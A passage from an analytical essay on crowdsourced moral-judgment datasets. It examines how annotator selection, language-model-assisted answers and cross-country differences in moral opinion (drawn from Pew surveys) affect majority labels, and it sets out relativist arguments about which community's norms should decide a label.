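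Many teams also require a record of earlier work. Park and colleagues accepted only workers who had completed more than 1,000 tasks and had an approval rate above 95%. This keeps out careless workers and automated accounts, but also people who do crowdwork only occasionally, so those who remain are close to being professional annotators.

Workers then had to pass tests. Social Chemistry used a quiz on the guidelines and a manual review of sample rules, followed by a trial pool in which the researchers read every rule a worker wrote. Ziems and colleagues required at least six correct answers out of seven, and six of the questions asked which moral foundation best fits a given rule. For "Lying is wrong", the correct answer was loyalty and betrayal. A worker who thought lying is wrong mainly because it hurts people, as many thoughtful people do, would have lost the point. Workers could miss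 one question, so the test did not require complete agreement with the researchers' scheme, but it favoured people who could learn and apply it.

The test for the SCRUPLES pairs comes closer to selecting workers for their opinions. Lourie and colleagues vetted workers with a program that estimates each worker's reliability from how often they agree with the others. Persistent disagreement is good evidence of carelessness when a question has a known answer, but on a moral question it may also reflect unusual moral views, and the program can't directly distinguish the two. If a tenth of the applicants share a coherent minority view and the vetting questions touch on it, the program will underestimate their reliability. The workers who pass will then agree with one another more than the applicants did.

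Screening out careless annotators can make the remaining group less representative. Some screening is still needed, because labels from people who do not read the items are useless, and Emelin and colleagues had to discard about 2,000 of some 14,000 stories even after a qualification round. A team could keep the group more representative by testing attention with factual questions about the text ("Who borrowed the car?") and leaving moral agreement out of the test. It could also ask for demographic details before the test, as well as after it, and report who failed.

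Workers also select themselves. The datasets that state their pay offered between $12 and a little over $15 an hour, and Emelin and colleagues note that the upper figure is about double the US federal minimum wage. These rates are fair by the platforms' standards but will not attract many people with well-paid jobs or no spare time. Some tasks also let workers avoid particular items. The Moral Integrity Corpus task warned of disturbing text and invited workers to skip anything that made them uncomfortable. Social Chemistry let workers mark a situation as dark or controversial and decline to write a rule for it. These measures protect workers, but they also mean that the people most upset by an item are the least likely to label it. Within the same dataset, the pool for a story about abuse may therefore differ from the pool for a story about a noisy blender.

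The steps compound. Suppose older people make up 20% of a country's adults, are half as likely as others to have an account, and are half as likely to pass the tests once they have one. Their share of the qualified workers is then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.80), or about 6%. If each of them also does half as many tasks as a younger worker, they supply only about 3% of the labels. This coverage error is large, even though no single step looks drastic and nobody set out to exclude older people.

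### A few people and many labels

Most papers that report demographics give the share of workers who belong to each group, but not the share of labels that come from it. Ziems and colleagues give both for politics. Conservative-leaning workers were 25% of the workers but wrote 22% of the annotations, so on average they wrote about 15% fewer each than the other workers. This difference is modest, but it could be far larger in a dataset where a few workers write most of the labels, and a table of workers' demographics would not show it.

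The averages show how much of a dataset can come from one person. Social Chemistry has 292,000 rules from 137 workers, or about 2,100 each. The Moral Integrity Corpus has about 600 sets of annotations per worker, and Moral Stories has about 90 finished stories per writer. UniMoral has far fewer, with 1,464 answers per language from up to 113 participants, or around 13 each. Kumar and Jurgens deliberately limited the work per person, asking for seven scenarios from people who had to explain their choices and thirty from people who only had to choose.

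Averages like these matter more when labels are not decided by a vote. In Social Chemistry, workers who label an action "bad" or "good" are instructed to record the judgment already expressed in the rule, not their own, so the moral judgment comes from the one person who wrote the rule. Workers can express doubt only by estimating what share of people would agree, which is a norm report, and most rules have just one set of such annotations. In Moral Stories, the writer likewise decides which action follows the norm and which breaks it, and other workers check that the story is adequate. People who later treat either dataset's labels as a majority's judgment are therefore mistaken.

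The 137 workers who wrote Social Chemistry's rules in 2020 also influenced later datasets. Moral Stories takes its norms from Social Chemistry, leaving out the controversial ones. Workers on the Moral Integrity Corpus could search the Social Chemistry rules for examples while they wrote. Delphi's training data combined Social Chemistry, Moral Stories, ETHICS, SCRUPLES and a fifth dataset on offensive posts, and Park and colleagues took the settings for MM-SCALE, a 2026 benchmark, from that combined collection. Their American and British annotators rated the actions afresh, but the situations in the benchmark still depend partly on what the Social Chemistry workers thought worth writing a rule about.

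### Answers written with a language model

All of this assumes that the account holders answered the questions themselves. That assumption is fairly safe for the 2020 datasets, which predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but much less safe for data collected since then.

Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts. From keystroke records and a classifier for machine-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In Zhang, Xu and Alvero's *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), 34% of participants on a popular research platform said they had used a model to help them answer open-ended questions. Both figures are for writing tasks, where a chatbot saves the most effort. The rate is probably lower for short moral items, because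 a worker who only has to click "wrong" or "not wrong" under a single sentence gains little by consulting a chatbot. Workers have more reason to use one for stories of several paragraphs and for tasks like UniMoral's longer version, which asks people to explain their choice and its consequences.

A worker's answers may come from a program. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one that fills in surveys by itself, and it passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. The experiment does not show how many people use such programs.

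For the descriptive reading, copied answers are worse than careless ones. Random clicking pulls the vote towards an even split, whereas a model tends to give the same answer each time, so copying it pushes the vote in one direction. Suppose 40% of a population would call an action wrong, and a popular chatbot's answer is "wrong". If 30% of annotators copy that answer and the rest answer for themselves, the share of "wrong" answers is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58%, and the majority label is a view that only a minority of the population holds. In this example, the label changes once more than one annotator in six copies the chatbot.

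When the chatbot sides with the majority, the label stays correct, but the item looks less contested than it is. If 60% of the population is on one side, copying at the same rate raises that side's share of the votes to 72%. The chance that the item passes a four-of-five agreement filter then rises from 42% to 59%. Similarly, Zhang, Xu and Alvero found that text from language models was more uniform than text people had written before ChatGPT, especially on sensitive questions about social groups.

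The usual corrections do not help much when a worker's verdict came from a language model. Weighting by age or politics relies on what the account holder reported, which does not describe the model. Screening workers by their agreement with others may even make matters worse, because people who consult the same chatbot will agree closely with one another. If developers then use the labels to test language models, part of the score measures how closely one model matches another.

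Some datasets involve a model openly, which makes its influence easier to assess. The software behind MM-SCALE compared each annotator's rating with a model's prediction and requested confirmation when the two differed by at least a point, though the annotator could keep the original rating. It requested confirmation for 5,284 of the 21,977 scenarios, and annotators changed their rating in 366 (6.9%) of them. Park and colleagues report that leaving out the reconfirmed scenarios hardly alters one of their main scores. They could make these checks because their system recorded the requests, but it would not have recorded a worker asking a chatbot in another window.

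Researchers who need to say which human population their labels come from can reduce the risk by logging keystrokes and pasted text, or by having people answer some of the items in person. Pew interviewed people face to face in India, but such interviews cost far more than tasks on a platform.

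## How far moral majorities differ between populations

An unrepresentative pool gives the wrong majority label for an item only when most of its members disagree with the target population's majority. Hendrycks and colleagues tested for this by having Indian workers relabel ETHICS examples. The majority label from ten workers, with ties broken at random, matched the existing label 93.9% of the time.

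### What the Indian check covered

Hendrycks and colleagues had already selected the items in this check heavily for agreement. They avoided divisive subjects, applied the four-of-five filter, and put the test set through a further round of consensus cleaning. These steps removed the items that divided Western workers, where even a small difference between countries can change the majority. If 95% of Western workers call an action wrong, Indian opinion must differ by more than 45 points to reverse the label, whereas six points are enough if only 55% do. The check therefore measures how often Indian workers agree with Western workers when the Western workers nearly all agree with each other. The match would probably have been much lower on the discarded drafts.

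Hendrycks and colleagues explain the mismatches in two ways that do not fit together well. In the main text, they take the Indian annotators' "accuracy" to suggest "some disagreement about the ground truth across different cultures". In the appendix, they say a small fraction of the mismatches may be cultural but suspect that many are misunderstandings. A worker who misreads "I gave my boss a piece of my mind", for example, could choose a different label without disagreeing about ethics. Asking the Indian workers to paraphrase the mismatched items would have helped separate the two explanations.

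Chance probably produced some of the mismatches too. In the earlier example, 922 items survive the filter and 42 of them are close. A fresh panel of ten people from the same population would contradict about 15 of the 922 labels, or 1.7%. Hendrycks and colleagues give no match rate for a second Western panel, so we can't tell how far the 6.1% mismatch rate exceeds the usual difference between two panels from the same population.

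The check also covers only crowdworkers. English-speaking Indians who take tasks on an American platform may well be closer in outlook to American crowdworkers than most Indians are, so comparing the two countries requires a population survey.

### Reversed majorities between countries

The survey behind Pew Research Center's *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026) covered more than 30,000 people in 25 countries in the first five months of 2025. Respondents said whether each of nine behaviours was morally unacceptable, morally acceptable or not a moral issue. The American figures come from a separate survey of 8,937 adults, which used "morally wrong" instead of "morally unacceptable". The combined share of "acceptable" and "not a moral issue" answers roughly corresponds to "not wrong" in ETHICS.

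The table shows the percentage of adults who condemn each behaviour, and the number of countries where more than half do.

| Behaviour | US | India | Lowest country | Highest country | Countries where most condemn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married people having an affair | 90 | 77 | 53 (France) | 92 (Indonesia, Turkey) | 25 of 25 |
| Using marijuana | 23 | 81 | 19 (Canada) | 91 (Indonesia) | 14 of 25 |
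| Viewing pornography | 52 | Not asked | 20 (Japan) | 85 (Indonesia, Nigeria) | 11 of 24 |
| Gambling | 29 | 83 | 27 (Canada) | 89 (Indonesia) | 10 of 25 |
| Having an abortion | 47 | 67 | 5 (Sweden) | 93 (Indonesia) | 9 of 25 |
| Homosexuality | 39 | 59 | 5 (Germany, Sweden) | 96 (Nigeria) | 6 of 25 |
| Drinking alcohol | 16 | 76 | 7 (Australia, Sweden) | 83 (Indonesia) | 5 of 25 |
| Getting a divorce | 23 | 65 | 4 (Sweden) | 65 (India) | 2 of 25 |
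| Using contraceptives | 8 | 48 | 1 (Sweden) | 48 (India) | 0 of 25 |

American and Indian majorities disagree on six of the eight behaviours that Pew asked about in both countries. A large gap between two countries can leave the majority view the same, while a smaller gap can reverse it. The two countries are 40 points apart on contraceptives, but most people in both do not condemn them. The gap on abortion is half as large, but a majority condemns it in only one of the two countries. The average difference between two populations therefore does not show which labels would change.

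Moral views are much closer in the three countries that supplied the ETHICS workers. Their majorities differ only on pornography, which 52% of Americans, 48% of Canadians and 44% of people in the UK condemn. Just under half of Americans object to abortion, more than twice the share in Canada or the UK. Pooling workers from these countries would therefore rarely change a majority label on Pew's topics, but it would hide a lot of American disagreement.

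Pew asked mostly about familiar moral controversies such as abortion, while the ETHICS writers avoided them and described situations such as running a blender at five in the morning. Three-quarters of the labels in the Pew survey would change between the US and India, and the match for ETHICS was 93.9%, but neither figure applies to the other kind of question.

National majorities can also reverse over time. The share of Kenyans who called divorce morally unacceptable fell from 59% in 2013 to 30% in 2025, while in India it rose from 53% to 65%. A label that matched majority opinion in Kenya when it was collected could be out of date by the time a developer uses it to test a model.

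Populations differed less sharply in the Moral Machine, the online game about car crashes. Edmond Awad and co-authors reported in 2018 on about 40 million decisions by players in 233 countries and territories. Players generally preferred to save people over animals, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. Countries differed mainly in how strong these preferences were, and the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Middle Eastern countries. In 2020 some of the same researchers published a study of 70,000 people in 42 countries who answered three versions of the trolley problem, in which one person's death would save several others. The three sacrifices ranked in the same order of acceptability in every country, but the level of acceptance varied substantially.

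Two countries can rank acts the same way and still have different majorities. If 80% of people in one country accept diverting a trolley and 55% accept pushing a man off a bridge, while the figures in another are 65% and 40%, both countries favor diverting over pushing, but most people accept pushing only in the first. The players chose to take part, and most were young, male and college-educated, so whole populations could differ more than their players did.

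### Groups within one country

A national majority view may not be the majority view of every large group in the country. In the US, 58% of women but 47% of men told Pew that viewing pornography is wrong. American Protestants and Catholics have opposite majority views on homosexuality, which 59% of Protestants and 34% of Catholics consider wrong. Groups can also differ widely and still share a majority view. Greek men are twice as likely as Greek women to consider homosexuality wrong (40% versus 20%), but "not wrong" is the majority view among both.

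Differences by education matter especially for crowdsourced labels because crowdworkers are often better educated than the public. In Mexico, 56% of adults consider marijuana use morally unacceptable, but the share is 70% among those without a secondary education and 39% among those with one. If a platform recruited only Mexicans with a secondary education, and they judged like others at their level, its majority label would be "not wrong", the opposite of the national majority's view.

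Less educated adults are more likely to condemn nearly every one of the nine behaviours, and older adults are more likely to condemn several. A young, educated pool will therefore tend to be too permissive about them. But in Canada, 85% of adults under 40 say affairs are wrong, compared with 73% of older adults, so a young Canadian pool would overstate disapproval of affairs.

Members of the same religion can also differ in their moral judgments from country to country. In Indonesia, 93% of Muslims surveyed consider abortion morally unacceptable, compared with about a third of Muslims in Israel. Among Christians, the share is a majority in the US, 40% in Spain and 7% in Sweden. Giving more weight to the Muslims or Christians in an American sample would therefore not make it representative of Indonesian or Swedish opinion.

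Studies of annotators have mostly found smaller gaps. In the fairness study by Lerner and colleagues, the odds of accepting unequal treatment of two online comments were 0.79 times as high for annotators whose education ended with high school as for college graduates. If 55% of graduates accept unequal treatment, that ratio implies that about 49% of the high-school group do, which changes the majority. The majority stays the same if 70% of graduates accept it, since the ratio then implies about 65% of the high-school group. Annotators' own judgments did not differ significantly by gender or race, or between Republicans and Democrats, although independents were less likely than Democrats to accept unequal treatment. Because the comments were contentious, small gaps were more likely to change the majority than in a typical dataset.

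The gaps in Social Chemistry 101 look smaller still. Forbes and colleagues had 50 workers annotate each of 400 rules and tested whether the workers' traits predicted their answers. The largest coefficient (0.104) was for women, who gave higher estimates of how many people would agree with the judgment of an action. Workers in more Democratic states also gave higher estimates (0.075). Age had no significant effect on any of the four kinds of answer analyzed. In the results table, only education significantly predicted ratings of how good or bad an action was (0.025), though the text also mentions women and younger workers.

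This is weak evidence that the workers had similar moral views. They had to record the rule's judgment, not their own, so a conservative and a liberal should have given the same answer. The estimates of agreement are norm reports, not statements of workers' own views. The question about cultural pressure came closer to workers' own experience, since it asked how much pressure they or people they knew felt. Politics was the only trait that predicted those answers, and the effect was slight (0.023).

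### Everyday conduct and advice

A study of everyday advice gives stronger evidence of stability. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn statements from personality questionnaires into 2,262 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one, someone in an office where people dislike conflict is deciding whether to confront a colleague who is spreading lies about their work or let it go. For each dilemma, ten annotators said which action was preferable. In all, 550 people gave about 23,000 answers.

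Taubenfeld and colleagues then calculated how often each group of annotators favoured the action that expressed a given trait. Americans, English people and everyone else were compared by nationality, and the rate for empathy was 42% in all three groups. For assertiveness it was 49%, 49% and 46%. Nationalities differed by at most four points on any of the four traits, and men and women by at most two. The widest gap between age groups was six points, with annotators aged 18 to 34 favouring the empathetic action 47% of the time and those aged 45 to 54 favouring it 41% of the time.

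These figures suggest that a demographic imbalance does not always distort a dataset. Replacing the American annotators with English ones would hardly have changed how often the empathetic or assertive action won support overall. But only about 7% of the answers came from people of other nationalities, and Pew found the same majority in the US and the UK on eight of nine far more contested subjects. The figures for "everyone else" also combine many countries into one small group, so opposite tendencies could cancel out.

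The rates are also averages over many dilemmas, so they can hide disagreement about particular ones. If men favoured the empathetic action in 42 dilemmas out of 100 and women favoured it in a different 42, both groups would have a rate of 42% but disagree about 84 dilemmas. Such an extreme split is unlikely, but the averages cannot rule out a smaller one. Preferring one action is also a weaker judgment than calling the other wrong. For example, someone may advise confronting the colleague without thinking it immoral to keep quiet.

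In each of UniMoral's six languages, Kumar and Jurgens found that participants chose the two available actions almost equally often. If the actions were numbered arbitrarily, this could happen whether speakers of different languages agreed about every dilemma or about none. Participants' reasons did differ by language. Arabic and Hindi speakers placed particular weight on people's rights, Spanish speakers on collective well-being, and Russian speakers on duty, while Chinese speakers gave more weight to politeness. But people can make the same choice for different reasons. For example, one person might return a lost wallet because the owner has a right to it, and another because a rule requires it.

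Comparing the majority for each dilemma across languages would be more informative, but UniMoral has only three annotators per dilemma in each language. If a population splits 60 to 40, two random panels of three people from it will reach opposite majorities 46% of the time. Many apparent reversals between Hindi and Spanish speakers could therefore be due to chance.

Eriksson and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison for ordinary behaviour, in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. They surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 combinations of a behaviour and a situation, such as laughing at a funeral or arguing in a library. Participants rated how appropriate each one was on a six-point scale. Societies that put care and liberty ahead of purity and loyalty were more permissive overall, especially about behaviour people consider vulgar,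 but stricter about behaviour that has bad effects on others in a particular situation.

Mälardalen University's press release *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025) nonetheless describes the similarities between societies as "much greater than the differences". Many everyday labels would therefore plausibly stay the same if the population changed. Some might not, because a society can share another's general pattern and still be a little more permissive throughout. Behaviour rated 3.8 on average in one society and 3.2 in another, for example, falls on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint.

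Students made up at least 55% of the sample, and the average age was 27, so some of the similarity may be due to participants being young and educated. The question was also about appropriateness rather than morality. Most people would consider singing in a library inappropriate, but fewer would call it morally wrong.

### The Delphi questionnaires of 2022

If groups of annotators judge differently, a model trained on one group's labels might reflect that group's outlook. In an early attempt to look for this, Fraser and colleagues tested Delphi, a 2021 model that gives moral verdicts, with standard questionnaires from moral psychology. They reworded the statements because Delphi could only rate an input as good, bad or neutral.

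In Delphi's answers, individual autonomy mattered most, followed by divinity and then community. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, care and fairness scored highest and loyalty lowest. On a scale of utilitarian attitudes, Delphi agreed with every statement that everyone's welfare counts equally and with none that endorsed harming some people for a greater good. Fraser and colleagues concluded that Delphi's morality tends to mirror that of "young, liberal, highly-educated Westerners", who they believed were also its typical annotators. Before running the tests, they had predicted that Delphi would resemble young, English-speaking North Americans, which makes the result more convincing than a likeness noticed afterwards.

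Other answers do not fit the description. Fraser and colleagues gave Delphi five stories about harmless but disgusting acts, including one about a family that eats its dog after a car has killed it, and Delphi rated all five as wrong. They had expected it not to condemn these acts, because earlier research had found that people who base morality on autonomy and harm seldom do. Delphi also rated 11 of 16 breaches of convention as wrong, such as putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. It was supposed to resemble young adults, but a group of 330 people aged 18 to 40 had given these breaches an average of only 0.2 on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 4.

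Some answers also depended heavily on wording. Two statements that religion can make an action right, one mentioning religious tradition and the other scripture, scored 3.5 and 10 out of 10. For the input "Aborting a baby", an early version of Delphi returned "It's murder", while a later version labeled it acceptable. An answer that a software update can reverse is poor evidence of what the annotators thought.

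Even a perfect resemblance would not show that the annotators caused it. Delphi began as a language model already trained on a large body of text, and its moral training included situations from Reddit and labels that recorded the judgment in a rule. Any of these could have produced an emphasis on care and fairness. The annotators' outlook is also partly a guess. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* repeats the demographic figures from the original dataset papers because the Delphi team had no direct access to the annotators. *A Word on Machine Ethics* points out that demographic traits are at best an imperfect guide to people's moral views.

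A better test would train otherwise identical models on labels that different groups gave to the same items. Lerner and colleagues did something close to this with their fairness judgments. The choice of group affected how the models behaved, but a model trained on one group's labels usually did not predict that group better than the other models did. The models predicted annotators aged 38 and over comparatively well whichever group had supplied the training labels, so inferring who had labelled the data from the group a model best matched would have pointed to older annotators too often. The Delphi study therefore suggests that annotators influenced the model, but it cannot show how much.

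### Which labels depend on the population

The choice of population probably matters least for plain cases of theft, cruelty or deceit in familiar settings, and for everyday acts that hardly anyone objects to. The Indian relabelling of ETHICS supports this, despite its limits, because most of its items were of these kinds. Pew's finding that a majority in each of 25 countries is against affairs also supports it. Even in these cases, the label is more reliable than the degree of agreement, which for affairs ranges from 53% in France to 92% in Turkey.

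When a dilemma nearly splits a population, a difference of a few points between groups can change the majority, and so can the random selection of a five-person panel. The advice dilemmas and the contentious fairness judgments include many such cases, so average gaps of two to six points don't mean that the majority on a single item is reliable enough to cite.

The choice of population affects the label most clearly on sex, abortion, alcohol, drugs, gambling and divorce, where a large majority in one country may disagree with a large majority in another. Taubenfeld and colleagues treat 80% agreement among their raters as a safeguard against the noise of using them as a proxy for the general population. A high threshold protects against chance error, but it measures agreement only within the pool, so it cannot detect when people outside the pool agree just as firmly on the opposite answer.

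Suppose an item reads "I drank a beer with dinner", and annotators judge it as Pew's respondents judged drinking alcohol. At least four of five random American adults would label it "not wrong" 82% of the time, while at least four of five random Indian adults would label it "wrong" 65% of the time. The item would then look clear-cut in both datasets, and American writers told to avoid divisive topics would have had no reason to leave it out.

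## Conventionalist claims: which community's norms decide

American and Indian panels would probably label "I drank a beer with dinner" differently. On the conventionalist reading, a community's norms decide whether the drinking was wrong, so we need to know which community's norms apply to the drinker to tell which panel gave the correct label.

### Benedict, Harman and Wong

In *Anthropology and the Abnormal* (1934), the anthropologist Ruth Benedict wrote that morality "is a convenient term for socially approved habits". One of her examples came from the Kwakiutl of North America's Northwest Coast. After a chief's sister and her daughter failed to return from a trip, he sent out a war party, which found seven men and two children asleep and killed them, though they had nothing to do with the loss. According to Benedict, the Kwakiutl regarded a death in the family as an affront that they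 could wipe out by giving away property or killing someone else, and the warriors went home feeling good. She thought her own society would consider people who felt good after such a killing abnormal, while on the Northwest Coast the misfits were those who found it repugnant.

Benedict also believed that most people are readily shaped by their society. If so, a panel of almost any five members could tell a researcher what their society approves of. That seems implausible in the United States today, where adults are split on abortion, with 47% calling it wrong.

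In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, the philosopher Gilbert Harman (1978) described a version of relativism on which "wrong" works like "tall". George may be tall for a man but not for a basketball player, and it makes no sense to ask whether he is tall without a comparison class. On this view, an act is likewise wrong only in relation to some set of moral demands. Harman traced these demands to agreements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that telling people they ought to do something implies that they have a motivating reason to do it, and they are likely to have one only if they have implicitly agreed with others on how to act.

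Harman distinguished relativism from respect for local custom. Drivers should keep left in England and right in France, but both duties follow from the single principle that one should drive on the side set by law and custom. A difference in duties supports relativism only if no shared principle explains it. Someone who thinks it wrong to eat beef in a Hindu village because it is wrong anywhere to offend one's hosts is therefore not a conventionalist, since a conventionalist holds that the village's norm needs no such principle behind it.

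David Wong's relativism is more moderate. He argues that morality exists to promote cooperation and individual flourishing, and that human nature limits which moralities can do this. For instance, any adequate morality will include some norm of returning good for good. Several moralities fit within these limits, and a society's culture determines which is true for that society. A society's acceptance of a norm is therefore not enough to make the norm true for it. If 95% of a community approved of forced marriage, Wong would still have to ask whether the norm respects the universal limits, and more votes from the same community would not help him answer.

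### The steps from a vote to a verdict

A conventionalist who concludes that an act is wrong because most annotators said so relies on five premises:

1. Most of the annotators who judged the act called it wrong.
2. Most members of community C would call it wrong too.
3. If most members of C would call it wrong, C's norms forbid it.
4. C is the community whose norms apply to the act.
5. An act is wrong if the norms that apply to it forbid it.

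A dataset shows only how the annotators voted. Whether C's members would agree with them depends on how well the annotators represent C. The final premise is conventionalism itself, to which Wong would add his universal limits. But even a perfect survey of C would not show that its members' opinions match its norms, or that C is the right community.

People's opinions can differ from their community's norms because people misapply their own standards. Relativists usually want to allow that a whole society can be mistaken about a moral question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, one way to do this is to hold that a judgment is true for a society if the society's fundamental standards support it, whether or not its members currently accept it. Suppose a community's deepest standards forbid needless cruelty, but most members approve of a needlessly cruel farming method they have never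 seen. The majority would label the method "not wrong", and on this version of relativism that label would be mistaken.

Tilley (2000), in *Cultural Relativism*, allows for an even looser connection between morality and what people approve of. He defines cultural relativism as the view that each culture has some moral judgments that are valid for it, but that no moral judgment is valid for everyone. This definition does not specify which feature of a culture makes a judgment valid for it, so "Eating veal is wrong" could be valid for a culture in which everyone eats veal and nobody objects. Someone who relies on majority labels needs a much tighter connection, and Tilley thinks the tighter versions of relativism are the least plausible.

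### Six candidates for the community

The tighter versions come in two main kinds. According to agent relativism, a judgment that an action is wrong is true if and only if the action conflicts with the norms of the culture of the person who did it. According to appraiser relativism, the relevant culture is that of the person making the judgment. In Tilley's example, Ruth does something that her culture's norms allow and Ravi's forbid, and Ravi says she acted wrongly. His statement is true under appraiser relativism and false under agent relativism.

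The deciding norms could also come from a community other than the agent's or the judge's. In one hypothetical case, a Swedish engineer in Jakarta opens a bottle of wine for two Australian visitors. Indian crowdworkers label the act, and a company uses their labels to train a chatbot for American customers. The table shows the verdict under each community's norms, estimated roughly from the share of adults who told Pew that drinking alcohol is wrong.

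| Whose norms apply | Community in the example | Share who condemn drinking | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person acting | Swedes | 7% | Not wrong |
| The person judging | Indians | 76% | Wrong |
| The place of the act | Indonesia | 83% | Wrong |
| The people affected | Australians | 7% | Not wrong |
| The AI system's users | Americans | 16% | Not wrong |
| All humanity | Everyone | Unknown | Unclear |

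Only 5 of the 25 countries in the Pew survey have a majority that condemns drinking. But two of the five are India and Indonesia, which together have about 1.7 billion people, so a vote of all humanity might go either way. The other verdicts are also approximate. Indonesians may disapprove of drinking but not expect a Swede to abstain in his own flat, in which case local norms would permit him to drink wine there.

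**The person acting.** It seems fair to judge people by rules that they grew up with and could be expected to know. But most short items in a dataset do not mention where the narrator comes from, which makes this standard hard to apply. Tilley objects more generally that agent relativism would let people settle moral disputes by taking a poll. Two Alaskans arguing about whether it would be right to go herring fishing already know that local norms allow it, so a poll would not help them. A majority label is the result of such a poll. A conventionalist could reply that the Alaskans are really arguing about what their community's deeper standards imply. This is reasonable, but it concedes that a majority can be wrong about its own community's morality.

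Tilley also objects that someone who peacefully resists racial discrimination in a society whose norms require such discrimination would be a wrongdoer by definition. A model that sided with that person would lose points on a benchmark built on that society's norms.

Under appraiser relativism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the more common of the two positions, an annotator who chooses "wrong" means roughly "wrong by the norms of my community". If three Americans label an item "not wrong" and two Indians label it "wrong", all five may be correct, and a count of three to two has no clear meaning. It is like asking five people whether George is tall when three are comparing him with jockeys and two with basketball players. Adding up the votes is sensible only if all the annotators come from one community.

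Separating a label from the people who gave it creates a related difficulty. In *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, Velleman (2013) compares moral statements to directions. "Washington Square is straight ahead" helps a pedestrian because the speaker and the listener are standing in the same place. On his account, "wrong" similarly contains an unspoken "for us", and it guides the people that "us" includes. A statement that names the community, such as "this practice is wrong for the Mbuti", becomes an ethnographer's report and doesn't guide anyone.

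If dataset makers label an act "wrong" without naming the community whose norms they mean, people elsewhere may apply the label where different norms hold. Naming the community makes the label precise, but the label then no longer guides action and is hard to distinguish from a descriptive finding about that community's norms.

One rule is to judge an act by the norms of the place where it happens. Travellers often follow this rule, and legal systems mostly do too. It works less well for acts without an obvious location, such as insulting someone in a group chat whose members live in six countries.

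**The people affected** have to live with the consequences, which is a good reason to consult them. But deciding who is affected takes a moral judgment. The Australians drank the wine, and the engineer's neighbours may have seen the bottles and taken offence. If offence counts as being affected, Indonesian norms apply after all.

One option is to label acts by the norms of the AI system's users. Lourie and colleagues warn that one community's norms may be inappropriate for another and urge practitioners to consider the norms of their users' communities. This option suits a chatbot that advises people about their own behaviour, but it works less well when an American user asks whether a Swede acted wrongly in Jakarta. It also means that the correct label for an act changes when the company starts selling the system in another country.

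The norms of all humanity could mean either those held by a majority of all people or those shared by every community. Shared norms probably cover unprovoked cruelty and some kinds of betrayal. But of the nine behaviours in the Pew survey, extramarital affairs were the only one that a majority condemned in every country. If wrongness depends on norms that all communities share, labels for more contested acts have no basis.

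### Pojman's objections and frames of reference

Louis Pojman, a philosopher who opposed relativism, asked how large a group must be for its approval to make an act right. If any size is enough, a serial killer could make his murders right by gathering a few like-minded friends. Pojman also pointed out that people belong to several societies at once. If those societies have conflicting moralities, someone who belongs to them will be both wrong and not wrong whatever he does.

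Seungbae Park's *Defense of Cultural Relativism* (2011) answers both objections with an analogy to physics. A car that travels at 50 km/h relative to the ground travels at 30 km/h relative to a bicycle doing 20 km/h in the same direction, and neither figure is the car's true speed. Any object can serve as a frame of reference, and so can a group of objects, such as a tree, a road sign and a rock. Park concludes that any number of people can likewise make up a culture. He accepts that the killer's murders are therefore right relative to a criminal culture that praises them.

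Park answers the objection about belonging to two societies by imagining Mary, an American Christian who has an abortion. The abortion is moral relative to American culture and immoral relative to Christian culture. Park sees no contradiction in this, just as a driver can be in motion relative to the ground and at rest relative to a passenger. Park thinks the culture Mary should consult beforehand depends on her interest. She can choose Christianity if she is interested in her future as a Christian, or American culture if she is interested in her future as an American.

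The analogy removes the contradiction, but it leaves a benchmark without a single correct label for each item. An exam question about a car's speed has no single correct answer if no frame of reference is stated or understood. Likewise, "I had an abortion" has no single correct label if communities differ about abortion. And if any number of people can form a culture, the four annotators who voted "wrong" on an item form one, and arguably the lone dissenter does too. Any answer a model gives will then fit some group's norms, so the benchmark can never show that a model made a mistake.

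The remedy is to name the community in the question. "Was this abortion wrong by the norms of the Catholic Church?" has one correct answer, at least when the community's norms are clear. But these labels are less useful than measurements of speed. If we know the speeds of the car and the bicycle relative to the ground, we can subtract to find the car's speed relative to the bicycle. No formula converts American norms into Indonesian ones, so a dataset maker who wants labels for a second community has to start again with new annotators.

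The choice of frame also matters more in ethics than in physics. Physicists can pick whichever frame makes a calculation easiest, because the car will arrive at the same moment in all of them. But Mary's choice of culture determines whether she should have the abortion. If she may choose based on her interests, she can pick the culture that permits what she already wanted to do, and its norms will not restrain her. The Stanford Encyclopedia says that choosing the relevant group "is itself a morally significant question". A developer who decides that American norms will determine a benchmark's labels has answered a moral question without putting it to the annotators.

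In *The Nature of Morality* (1977), Harman held instead that when loyalties are divided, the conventions of all the groups a person belongs to determine that person's obligations. Mary would then face two conflicting sets of demands, which may be a fair description of her situation. A dataset that keeps one label per item cannot record that conflict.

### Crowdworkers and a Reddit forum

On Park's view, any five annotators form a culture. Velleman uses "community" more strictly, for people who regularly interact. In his account, such people need to understand each other quickly and make themselves understood. Each person assumes that the others want and believe roughly the same things, and tries to meet that expectation in return. Over time they converge on shared ways of acting and on what counts as a reason for acting.

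The five crowdworkers who judge a short ETHICS item don't deal with one another while judging it. Each answers alone, and none has to explain a vote to the other four. Some crowdworkers talk on their own forums and may share norms about fair pay for a task, but that doesn't give them shared norms about how to treat a sister-in-law. Their votes may still be evidence of the norms where they live, but researchers would need to know where that is, and the surviving ETHICS data does not show this.

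The Reddit forum behind SCRUPLES and the long ETHICS stories looks more like a community. Its rules require posters to begin the title with a tag showing whether they have already done something or are only considering it. Commenters give their verdicts in fixed abbreviations, which mean that the poster, the other person, everyone, or no one is in the wrong, or that more information is needed. Everyone can see and vote on these verdicts. A regular reader learns what the forum approves of and can expect other regulars to have learned it too.

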